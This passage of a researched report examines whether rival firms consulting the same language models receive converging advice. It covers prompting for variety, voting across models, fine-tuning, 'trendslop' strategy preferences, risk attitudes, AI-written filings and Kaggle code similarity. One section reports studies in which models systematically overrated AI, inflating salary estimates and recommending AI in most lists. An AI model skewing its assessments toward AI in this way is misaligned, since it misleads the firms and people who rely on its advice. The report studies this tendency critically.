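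On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a prompt asking for one answer. With the fully tuned version of Tulu, it recovered about two-thirds of the variety the model had before tuning. People also noticed the difference when they rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Human rating of variety | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
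|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the gain in variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a prompt that simply asked for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o's coverage after 100 answers was 92.8% with the simple prompt and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. A manager can probably get much of the benefit by asking for ten options instead of one.

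The standard version of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Asking the model to think step by step before listing its answers increased variety further and, in larger models, improved quality. Step-by-step thinking produced less variety when the prompt asked for only one answer. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the quality, and it may itself give typical text higher scores. The tests also didn't include business decisions, where an option may be unusual because it is bad.

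Another approach is to give the model a persona. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and also tried four other changes of wording. The poet persona more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The labelling model also failed to classify more of the answers, and nobody checked the quality of the answers.

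The changes in wording mostly made each model's own answers more varied. They did less to increase the differences between models, and on one of the three measures they did not increase them at all. A persona may therefore help a planner see more possibilities without making the firm's advice very different from a rival's.

Longer lists don't guarantee different decisions either. Suppose every grocer receives the same five options. If each picks one at random, any two grocers will pick the same option 20% of the time. If each asks the model which option is best, they may all choose the app again.

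### Polling several models

A firm can also put one question to several models and take the most common answer, hoping that errors will cancel out. This can fail when the models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses because the test was multiple-choice.

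Voting can also make rivals more alike. Suppose each answer to a question about expansion independently has a 60% chance of being "expand". Two firms that each take one answer match 52% of the time. If each firm takes the majority of five answers, they match 57% of the time, and with 15 answers, 66%. A larger vote makes each firm's decision less random, but it also makes all of them more likely to choose the answer that the models already give most often.

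Averaging has a similar limit when the judgements are numbers, such as sales forecasts. Ross and colleagues give a formula for it. Let σ² be the variance of one model's remaining judgement, ρ the average correlation between models, and N the number of models. Then

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks only the first term. In the trading experiment, one model had a variance of 0.021, and the second term was 0.010. By this formula, three models lower the variance to about 0.014, achieving two-thirds of the possible reduction. The variance stays above 0.010 however many models the firm adds.

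Reading the separate answers preserves more variety than combining them by vote, which discards any minority view. Someone at the firm still has to decide whether the minority is right. The firm could also give several copies of one model different roles, such as finance director and sceptical customer. This is another form of persona prompt, so it may make the arguments more varied without adding many ideas.

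### Company data and further training

Private data could fill gaps in the public text that all the models learned from. For example, a grocer's sales records may show that customers at one branch buy lunch at three in the afternoon, which no model could have learned from the internet.

To consider how much this might help, Ross and colleagues divide the remaining part of a model's judgement into a component common to its model family, one that comes from circumstances all the models share, and one specific to each user of a model. If each accounts for a third of the variance, two firms that use the same model have judgements with a correlation of 2/3. If one firm switches to a different family, the correlation falls to 1/3. The firms need different information to lower it further.

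Shared information can do a lot of damage when it is wrong. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which every model received the same false commentary, claiming that the stated value of a share was 25 to 30% too high. When models did all the trading, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as when traders bought and sold at random. Rival firms also share information when they paste the same industry report into their models, even if the models differ.

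It is less clear that private records make the advice more varied. They change the model's input, which may preserve differences between firms, as it may have done between the parties in AI-mediated negotiations. But competitors' records may describe the same customers and rising costs. Five grocers that upload spreadsheets showing a fall in lunchtime sales could still receive the same advice. A firm can run a rough check by asking its question several times with the data and several times without. If the recommendations are the same, the data have not made the advice more specific to the firm.

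Some firms also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 739 real conversations to imitate people being asked to donate to charity. The model reproduced the spread of real donations about as well as GPT-4.1 did with verbalized sampling. So a modest amount of specific human data can move a model away from its default behaviour. If a firm fine-tuned a model on its own past plans, the advice might become less like the advice its rivals get, but more like what the firm has always done.

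Fine-tuning can also target variety directly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) presents it as a remedy for both too little variety and too much. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews methods that keep good but rare answers in the training data or explicitly reward novelty. Slocum and colleagues propose changing the penalty in the training algorithm. A firm could try these methods on an open model that it runs itself, but with a closed commercial model, the firm depends largely on the developer to use them.

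### Writing ideas down first

People at a firm can write down their own ideas before anyone asks a model. This takes little effort and preserves ideas they might not have had after seeing the model's list. It may not be enough, though. Participants in *Partnering with Generative AI* also wrote an idea down first, and only the version built around the model asking questions avoided a loss of variety. A firm might therefore have the model question its draft before asking for alternatives.

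Written drafts could matter even if they make managers only moderately less likely to adopt the model's idea. In the earlier example, ten firms follow a shared judgement half the time, and the chance that all ten fail is 1.1%. If written drafts led them to follow it only a quarter of the time, that chance would drop to 0.1%. Nobody has measured an effect of this size, but a firm that dates and keeps its drafts can compare them with its final plans and count how often the model's idea replaced its own.

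## Which business strategies do the models favour?

When language models have to choose between two broad strategies, they mostly pick the one that current management writers praise. In the main study of such choices, leading models recommended a distinctive product over a cheap one, and technology that helps workers over technology that replaces them. In other experiments, models recommended AI itself, avoided financial risk and gave firm opinions about well-known companies. Some of these tendencies appeared in every model tested, while others varied with the developer or the wording of the question.

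### Seven either-or choices

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) put seven common dilemmas to seven models for their Harvard Business Review article, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. They tested Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Mistral and two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and GPT-5, the latter through OpenAI's API. They gave each model each dilemma 50 times and required it to pick one side.

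| Choice | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|
| Differentiation (a distinctive product at a higher price) or commoditisation (a standard product at low cost) | Differentiation |
| Augmentation (technology that helps workers) or automation (technology that replaces them) | Augmentation |
| Long-term or short-term performance | Long-term |
| Collaboration with other firms or competition against them | Collaboration |
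| Decentralised or centralised authority | Decentralised |
| Radical or incremental innovation | Not named in the article's text |
| Exploration or exploitation | Models split; ChatGPT favoured exploration |

The article states the first three results outright and describes collaboration as recurring advice. The entry for decentralisation is less certain because the word appears only in a list of terms with pleasant associations.

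On most of the choices, the seven models' averages were close together and on the same side. Romasanta and his co-authors coined "trendslop" for this preference for fashionable ideas over reasoning about the case. They trace it to the training text. Online business writers praise unique products far more often than efficient supply chains, they argue, even though Walmart and Costco built huge businesses on low costs. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

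Press reports give different sizes for the study. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports 15,000 simulations across seven models, while IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* mentions tens of thousands of queries. The study's own article describes 50 runs for each model and choice (2,450 runs), plus more than 15,000 trials that varied the prompt and more than 15,000 that varied the company. If those two larger sets don't overlap, the total exceeds 32,000, and "tens of thousands" is right. But both sets used only ChatGPT, so the finding that different models agree is based on the 2,450 runs.

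### Rewording the question or describing the company

In the prompt trials, the researchers reversed the order of the options, told ChatGPT that it was the manager, demanded a list of pros and cons, or promised a reward for success. These changes reduced the share of favoured answers by less than 2% for differentiation and augmentation. On the other five choices, they shifted the answers by 22% on average, sometimes towards the favoured side and sometimes away from it. Most of that shift came from reversing the order of the options, which made the favoured answer 19% less likely.

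Describing the company had a smaller effect. The prompts presented it as, for example, a multinational, a technology start-up, a bank, a healthcare provider or a non-profit, in anything from a bare label to a detailed description. The share of favoured answers shifted by 11% on average, again in both directions. The article doesn't say whether this means per cent or percentage points. Either way, if ChatGPT had favoured one side 90% of the time without a description, an average shift away from that side would have left the share at about 80%.

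However, an average can hide the cases that matter most. A bank and a hospital might both be right to favour the long term, whereas a firm three weeks from running out of cash needs short-term advice. To show that ChatGPT ignores a company's situation, researchers would need to find cases where experts agree that the advice should change, then count how often ChatGPT's advice does change.

An experiment on personal investment advice shows that a model can receive a detailed description and use little of it. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other circumstances varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, built each client a portfolio from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo then fitted simpler statistical models to the results to see which facts about a client predicted the portfolio. In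 most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88% of the predictive weight and income for very little, a pattern they call heuristic collapse.

The concentration score is the sum of the squares of each fact's fraction of the weight. Ten facts with equal weight would score 0.1, while a single fact with 88% of the weight contributes 0.77. GPT-4o's decisions about how much to invest in shares scored 0.78. The GPT-5.4 models spread the weight more evenly, especially the largest.

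Yet the newer GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios than GPT-4o did. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap between two clients' portfolios was 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.33 to 0.38 for the GPT-5.4 models. Making the models search the web first raised the overlap by 0.04 to 0.09 for the GPT-5.4 models but did not change it for GPT-4o. Ross and Lo suggest that searching drew the newer models towards a common set of current products. If the same happens with corporate advice, letting a model look up the latest market news could make its recommendations to rivals more alike.

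Ross and Lo did not test human advisers on the same clients, and those advisers may also rely heavily on stated risk tolerance. No one knows which fact would dominate in advice to companies. It could be as vague as a chief executive's remark that the firm is ambitious.

### What a forced choice leaves out

Few executives ask a consultant to choose between two words, as the forced-choice tests asked the models to do. When ChatGPT could answer freely, it often recommended both options, such as a distinctive product and the lowest costs. Romasanta and colleagues call this the hybrid trap, because strategy scholars have long warned that firms attempting both may do neither well. Such an answer leaves the decision to the managers, so the forced choices probably overstate how often a conversation with a model settles a firm's strategy.

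The study also treats an even split between the two sides as neutral, which is doubtful. A good adviser might recommend the long term to most firms because most would benefit. No managers or consultants answered the same questions, so the results don't show whether the models agree with one another more than people in business already do. The labels may also have affected the answers, since "commoditisation" sounds undesirable and a manager who rejected it might still accept a plan to have the lowest costs in the industry.

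Firms that all follow the advice to differentiate may still do so in different ways. Suppose a grocer can differentiate in ten ways but can compete on price in only one. The table gives the chance that two grocers make the same choice under three assumptions.

| | Same broad strategy | Same market position |
|---|---|---|
| Each differentiates half the time and picks one of the ten ways at random | 50% | 27.5% |
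| Each differentiates 90% of the time and picks a way at random | 82% | 9.1% |
| Each differentiates 90% of the time, and two that do so pick the same way 40% of the time | 82% | 33.4% |

In the second row, a shared preference for differentiation makes the grocers' broad strategies more alike but spreads the grocers out in the market, because fewer of them compete for the lowest price. In the third row, the model also suggests how to differentiate, and the grocers end up close together in the market. The trendslop study measured only the first column. To measure the second, a researcher would have to ask each model what the firm should offer that its competitors do not, and compare the answers.

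### Recommending AI

Models often suggest AI in response to open questions. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) used 100 prompts to ask 11 models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas. None of the prompts mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nearly every list of start-up ideas and fields of study included it, compared with 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists. The share of lists that included AI ranged from 57% to 86% across models.

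These figures alone do not show a bias. The prompts asked for the best or most promising options "right now", or used similar wording, and AI may belong on many such lists. The researchers also cite other work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

To test whether the models overrate AI, Trabelsi and her co-authors had them estimate the pay for 2,004 jobs whose actual pay was listed in US government records. Half were AI jobs, each matched with a non-AI job in the same occupation, state, industry and year. On average, the estimates were 11.0% too high for the AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the others.

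They also swapped the titles within 495 pairs of jobs and kept all other details the same. An AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7% more. In another test, the models estimated how many degrees and certificates university programmes had awarded. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by 28% more than those for closely related computing programmes, so a general enthusiasm for technology can't explain the whole result.

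All 11 models overrated AI in both the salary and the degree estimates, which makes this the best-supported case of a tendency shared by models from different developers. The estimates were also compared with official records, a benchmark that the trendslop study lacks. Estimating a salary is very different from planning a product range. But if a model also overrates AI when it compares business ideas, every firm that consults it will tend to be told that an AI project is more promising than it is.

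### Large companies and falling shares

Models also favour some companies over others. In *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), six models decided whether to buy or sell each of 427 stocks from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For every company, a seventh model had invented equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell, each predicting a 5% price change. Because the evidence was balanced, any consistent choice had to come from the model's own preferences or from quirks in the invented reasons.

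Each model decided ten times whether to buy or sell each share. The researchers calculated a score by dividing the absolute difference between the number of buy and sell decisions by ten. A score of 0 means an even split, and a score of 1 means the same decision every time. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the quarter of companies with the highest market value and 0.67 for the quarter with the lowest. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.43 and 0.40, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Scores differed significantly with company size in four of the six models.

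The results show that some models make more one-sided decisions about large companies, perhaps because so much more has been written about them. Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for large companies, but the score cannot show that, because nine decisions to buy and one to sell give 0.8, as do nine to sell and one to buy. One-sided decisions can produce correlated bets in either direction, since every investor who consults the model gets the same advice.

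In the test of investment styles, all six models sided more often with reasons that assumed a recent price trend would reverse, which investors call a contrarian position, than with reasons that assumed it would continue. The gap between the two win rates was statistically significant in four models. It ranged from 0.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not significant, to 0.68 for Qwen3-235B.

These leanings also withstood contrary evidence. When the researchers raised the predicted price change in the opposing evidence from 5% to 15% and left it at 5% in the supporting evidence, most models still changed their decision less than 60% of the time. In a related test with only opposing evidence, the models nearly always changed their decision. Lee and colleagues caution that the design suits reasoning models poorly, because a model that works step by step can simply compare the numbers. The models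 in the experiment are also from 2025 or earlier.

Industry preferences differed more from model to model. The sector with the most one-sided decisions was energy for Llama 4 Scout, technology for DeepSeek-V3 and utilities for Qwen3-235B. Investors who use different models might therefore hold firm views about different industries. This result is weaker than it looks, because some gap between the highest and lowest of 11 sectors would appear by chance.

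### Attitudes to risk

Strategy often means choosing between a safe plan and a risky one that pays more on average. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models many such choices between two investments. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns scatter around their average. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The researchers then described each model's choices with a formula:

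value = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent, and β measures risk aversion. If β is zero, only the expected return affects the model's choice.

All 12 models had a β above zero, meaning they were averse to risk. The values ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). If a grocer were choosing between a safe plan with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% and a risky one with 12% and 30%, a model with the lower β would score the safe plan 5.6 and the risky one 8.8, while a model with the higher β would score them 4.4 and 0.1. Two risk-averse models can therefore give rival firms opposite advice. A model's risk aversion can also be changed, since Buchanan and Foster were able to set one open model's β to a chosen value through further training.

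A second study from July 2026, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026), compared six models with 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone through wind, judging how urgently patients needed care, and investing. Both the models and the people rated the danger as well as acting, so the researchers could distinguish a model that rates the danger as low from one that accepts more of it. The models' risk attitudes covered a much narrower range than the people's.

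Part of that difference comes from sample size, since six random draws from a bell curve span, on average, only about half the range of a hundred draws. The more important comparison for an industry is between a hundred managers and one model that advises them all. For a given level of perceived danger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the same action 99.7% of the time on average, and even Grok 4, the least consistent, did so 80.3% of the time. Cautious and daring managers who followed such a model would act much more alike.

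### How stable are the dispositions?

Sun and colleagues compared six models in three tasks, and five of them kept the same order from most cautious to most daring in all three. This consistency across tasks is good evidence that those models have a stable disposition towards caution or daring. Grok 4, however, was the most daring model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the ranking in the drone task had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other rankings, which could be chance. Six models are too few to show whether Grok 4 is a rare exception.

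Irrelevant details can also affect the models' choices, especially when the options are close in value. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, all the models that Buchanan and Foster tested preferred it, and the order of the options never changed that choice in the seven open models. Order alone determined 14% of those seven models' choices when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% when the two investments were about equally good by the model's own standards. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than both also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two.

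The wording of the prompt also affected how averse to risk the models were. When the researchers put the same figures in a compact table, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and that of Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. Gemma 4, a Google model, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings. Some of the nearly fourfold gap between models in the main experiment is therefore due to the wording of its prompt. Four models also repeated the test, giving an explanation before each choice. All four stayed averse to risk, two more strongly than before and two less, and the order of the options had a larger effect.

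The models' preferences thus seem more stable in direction than in strength. A model that strongly favours one side, as ChatGPT did with differentiation, may give every firm the same answer. When the options are finely balanced, rivals may get different answers merely because they listed the options in a different order. This arbitrary variation would make their decisions less alike, but not if they all used the same consultant's template, with the options in the same order.

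The table separates what the models had in common from what varied, and lists the most recent models in each study.

| Study | Common to the models | Differed between models | Most recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romasanta and colleagues | Differentiation, augmentation and the long term | Exploration or exploitation | GPT-5; no versions given for the other developers |
| Trabelsi and colleagues | Overrating AI | How often AI appeared in lists | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 |
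| Lee and colleagues | A contrarian leaning, significant in four of six | Favoured sectors and firmness of opinion | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout |
| Ross and Lo | Heavy use of stated risk tolerance in most | More even use of client facts in GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
| Buchanan and Foster | Aversion to risk | Strength of the aversion | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 |
| Sun and colleagues | A narrower range than people's | Order from cautious to daring | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

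Only the study of pro-AI bias includes models from the middle of 2026, with their reasoning switched off or minimised where possible. None of the six studies covers models released after July. The trendslop experiment would be cheap to repeat on each new model, with reasoning on, the options in both orders and plainer words than "commoditisation". Repeating it would show whether an update changes which option a model favours. If it did, the strategic advice to every firm that relies on that model could change in the same week.

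## Have company documents and decisions become more alike since ChatGPT?

Risk disclosures in American companies' annual reports have become more standardised since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and AI-written text is one likely cause. No published study appears to have tested whether the companies' decisions have also become more alike. The closest evidence comes from programming contests, where competitors' code became more alike in its details while their methods stayed about as varied as before.

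### Annual reports and earnings calls

One possible sign of AI writing is a sentence that calls something "not just" one thing but another. According to Fortune (2026), the magazine Barron's found this phrasing in 49 documents from large American companies in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. Two of the companies, Citizens Financial Group and Synopsys, said their communications teams use AI. But the phrase was a cliché before ChatGPT, so counting it can't show whether AI wrote the sentences.

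A much larger study looked at risk factors, the section of an annual report in which a listed American company describes what could go wrong. Giulia Redigolo of Esade business school summarises it in an article, *When AI writes risk*, and a podcast, *From progress to loss*. She and Niccolò Marcarini analysed more than 5 million sentences from 2019 to 2024 and found that AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT's release. Sections with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised, more repetitive over time and less specific to the company.

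Standardisation makes different companies' texts more alike. Repetition over time may only mean that a company has copied its own text from last year, which does not make that text more like other companies'.

Investors seemed to learn less from filings with more AI text. In the minutes after these filings came out, trading was lighter, and prices moved less and took longer to adjust. Redigolo suggests that template-like language hides new information, or that investors have stopped reading closely because they expect to find little. Small investors traded more, though, and the study found no clear fall in how well prices reflected information overall.

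On quarterly earnings calls, executives read prepared remarks and then answer questions, mostly from analysts. Irons (2025), in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, used two commercial detectors to look for AI-like text in both parts. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023, such text increased significantly in the prepared remarks but not in the answers. Staff can use a model to draft the remarks in advance, but executives have to answer questions on the spot. A change in the economy or in the topics of the day would probably have affected both parts, since they cover the same quarter.

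AI-like text was more common at smaller, younger firms. It was more positive, expressed less uncertainty and contained more statements about the future. Share prices followed its tone less closely than the tone of other text, and Irons concludes that AI-like text may mute investors' reactions.

*More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. When calls contained more AI-generated language, the market responded more strongly to earnings, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices was smaller, and analysts' forecasts were more accurate. These differences were larger when the chief executive normally spoke less clearly. The two results may be compatible. If models make everyone's remarks sound cheerful, investors learn less from a cheerful tone, even if clearer explanations help them understand the figures. Both results concern how investors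 respond to a company's call, not how much the call resembles a rival's.

### How the measurements can mislead

A detector gives each passage a score and labels it as AI-generated if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold labels fewer human passages as AI (false positives) but misses more AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages of everyday writing, such as news, reviews and CVs. Pangram, a commercial detector, made almost no errors on medium and long passages. An open-source detector labelled about 30 to 78% of human text as AI.

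Even a small error rate matters when people write most of the text. Suppose a detector wrongly labels 5% of human sentences and misses 10% of AI sentences. Before ChatGPT, when people wrote nearly everything, it would have labelled about 5% of sentences as AI. A 38% rise brings that to 6.9%. If x is the true share of AI sentences, then

0.90x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.069

and x is only about 2.2%. Redigolo's article gives the rise but not the share it started from, so the 38% alone doesn't show how much of the risk sections models now write. There is also a danger of circular reasoning. If a detector treats stiff, predictable prose as a sign of AI, it will label boilerplate as AI-generated whoever wrote it, and AI use will then seem to go with boilerplate.

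Newer detectors rarely mistake human writing for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. Two labelled none of the 495 human passages as AI, and the third wrongly labelled 4%. But when a model imitated an author's style from five sample passages, the detectors missed 10 to 18% of its text overall and 24 to 29% of its scientific text. A company that gives a model last year's risk section and asks for an update is doing something similar, so detectors may undercount AI text in filings.

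Running an AI detector on documents from before ChatGPT gives a rough check on false positives. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) did this for ten sources of government documents in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, using Pangram's detector and some funding from Pangram. The share of text labelled as AI was near zero in every source in 2021, but by 2026 it averaged 7% across the Chinese sources and 5% across the American ones. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that such traces may reveal more about how offices produce documents than about the people who make policy. The same would be true of a company whose lawyers draft the risk section with a model that the chief executive doesn't use.

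Similarity scores have a different weakness, because they rise whenever companies have the same things to write about. If interest rates go up, ten retailers will all warn about borrowing costs, and their reports will look more alike. AI is one such topic. According to FactSet, a financial data company, 94% of information technology companies and 91% of financial companies in the S&P 500 mentioned it on their earnings calls for the last quarter of 2025. Companies also copy one another. *Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) finds widespread similarity in how 828 American companies write about climate change and attributes it to imitation.

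The trend towards boilerplate is also older than ChatGPT. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites 2017 research that found American annual reports were growing longer and more redundant. In 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, finalised rules against long, generic risk factors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*. This was midway through the period Redigolo and Marcarini studied, so the rules could explain some of the shortening they found.

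Shared software influenced company reports even before it could write them. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* found that companies that expected many machine readers avoided words that algorithms treat as negative. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* reports that investors processed information faster after ChatGPT's launch, while firms with more AI-assisted readers voluntarily disclosed less information. A weaker reaction to a filing could therefore come from how investors read or from what companies leave out. Padded text may also weaken the reaction, whether a person or a model writes it, since *Bloated Disclosures* (2023) links padding in company reports to less efficient prices.

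*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,262 papers from 44 meetings of CHI, an academic conference on how people use computers. Phrases shared between papers became more common from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but were back at their historical level by 2026. Vocabulary became more varied. Data from only 2019 to 2024 would have shown mostly the rise in shared phrases, which could be mistaken for an effect of language models.

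The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* draws on about 490,000 earnings call transcripts from 5,198 American firms between 2000 and 2025. Researchers could use transcripts like these to measure how similar rivals' remarks were in the two decades before ChatGPT.

### Similar code, different methods

The best field evidence on whether people who share AI tools make the same choices comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026). Burtch collected 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Kaggle is a website where contestants compete to write the best program for a given problem, usually one that makes predictions from data. Contestants in the same contest face the same problem and rules, so their choices are much easier to compare than those of two companies.

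Burtch began with a choice that most programmers consider unimportant. Programs that use random numbers often start from a fixed number, called a seed, so that others can reproduce the results. Many programmers choose 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used this number, and by May 2026 the figure was 91.9%. The share had been growing by 0.31 percentage points a month, and after the release that rate increased by 0.92 points, to about 1.2. (The paper's text gives the new rate as 0.92, but in its own equation this is the increase.)

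He then compared whole programs by two methods. TF-IDF counts the words and symbols in each program and gives more weight to rare ones, so it measures how similar the wording is. An embedding model trained on code measures how similar the programs are in purpose and approach. To check this, Burtch made artificial programs that combined five approaches with five naming styles. The embeddings placed programs with the same approach closer together, while TF-IDF did so for programs with the same naming style. In the real submissions, he removed the comments and hid the seeds so that neither could affect the result.

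For each contest, Burtch calculated the average distance between submissions, which is one minus their similarity. He also calculated the effective rank, roughly the number of independent ways in which the submissions differ:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the variation that lies in direction k. If submissions vary equally in ten directions, the effective rank is 10. If 90% of the variation lies in one direction and the rest is split equally among the other nine, the effective rank is about 1.7.

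The table shows how the monthly trend changed after ChatGPT's release.

| | Level at release | Change in monthly trend | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in wording | 0.78 | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 |
| Distance in approach | 0.56 | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to 0.0006 |
| Effective rank of wording | 33.5 | −0.160 | −0.239 to −0.081 |
| Effective rank of approach | 25.2 | +0.044 | −0.019 to 0.106 |

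Over three and a half years, distance in wording fell by a total of about 0.07 and effective rank by almost 7. For approach, neither measure changed significantly. The distance result is weak evidence that approaches stayed varied, because its confidence interval includes a decline as steep as the one in wording. The effective rank is better evidence, because even at the bottom of its interval, it would have fallen by less than 1 from a level of 25.

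The code converged mostly in routine matters, such as the names of variables and the commands for loading data and drawing charts. The contestants' use of machine-learning algorithms, which is more central to an entry, did not converge. The pattern was similar among contestants who had joined Kaggle before ChatGPT's release, so an influx of beginners who rely on AI does not explain it.

One of Burtch's tests does give some evidence of convergence in approach. He trained a classifier to recognise AI-written comments in code and used it to estimate how much the entrants in each contest had used AI. Where the AI share was 10 percentage points higher, the average distance was 0.017 lower for wording and 0.009 lower for approach, both statistically significant differences. The effective rank of approach again did not change significantly. The paper's claim of no evidence of convergence in approach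 is therefore slightly too strong.

Burtch's explanation is that people make the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model. A contestant, for example, may ask for a particular algorithm without specifying the seed. If executives do the same, a grocer's chief executive might decide to open city-centre shops and have a model write the announcement. Companies' announcements would then become more alike, but their decisions would not. Burtch considers convergence in approach more likely when users delegate the main decision, as an executive would by asking a model where to expand.

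Kaggle also gives contestants more reason to differ than many companies have. A public leaderboard quickly shows them whether an unusual idea works, while a company may wait years to find out. And Burtch could study only the code that contestants chose to publish.

Even so, similar code may have had a downside. During a contest, the public leaderboard scores entries on one part of the test data, and a private leaderboard scores them on another part. In contests where submissions were more alike, contestants' scores fell further from the public leaderboard to the private one. They may all have tuned their programs to the same quirks in the data they could see, which would be a small example of correlated bets. But contests differ in many other ways, and Burtch does not claim that the similarity caused the falls.

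### More new combinations of software

Programmers who use AI also seem to try more new tools. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) in open-source projects on the code-sharing website GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the functions from American contributors.

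Daniotti and colleagues then compared each programmer's work at different levels of AI use. A level of 30% was associated with 2.2% more new libraries (ready-made components of code) and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. It was also associated with 2.4% more contributions, so part of the increase may reflect more work. The researchers caution that their design is not ideal for identifying cause and effect.

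Each programmer can work with a wider range without the group becoming more varied. Suppose one grocer sells only bread, another sells only fish, and both add coffee. Each has doubled its range, but the two shops now have a product in common. Daniotti and colleagues report that AI use was associated with combinations that were new to everyone, not just to the programmer, which is evidence against a narrowing of the whole field. But a count of new combinations can't show whether programmers' usual choices became more alike.

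### How to test companies' decisions

There appears to be no comparable study of rivals' investments, product lines, acquisitions or market entries. In a closely related project, *Artificial Intelligence, innovation, and product market dynamics*, Song and Gomes plan to use data on firms' AI workers, prices, sales and filings to study how investment in AI affects product differentiation. The project concerns the effects of AI adoption in general, not the effects of competitors consulting the same model.

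To test for convergence directly, researchers would score how similar two rivals' decisions were before and after the firms adopted language models, then compare pairs that share a model with pairs that do not. Suppose they record how often two grocers open the same type of shop and get these invented results.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that share a model | 52% | 64% | +12 points |
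| Pairs that do not | 52% | 58% | +6 points |

Both groups became more alike, perhaps because city-centre rents fell for everyone. The estimated effect of sharing a model is the difference between the two changes, 6 points. With many pairs and periods, researchers could estimate it from an equation:

similarity = pair effect + period effect + δ × shared model + error

The pair effect accounts for any lasting resemblance between two firms, and the period effect accounts for changes that affect the whole industry. "Shared model" is 1 once both firms use the same model and 0 otherwise, so δ is the extra similarity that goes with sharing a model. The margin of error has to account for the fact that each firm appears in several pairs.

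The comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful. Chatterji and colleagues found that the first American listed companies to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise were more highly valued than others and relied more on intangible assets, such as software and brands. These companies may have been growing more alike anyway. Researchers could check whether the gap between the groups was already widening before adoption, or repeat the calculation with a false adoption date and see whether it still finds an effect.

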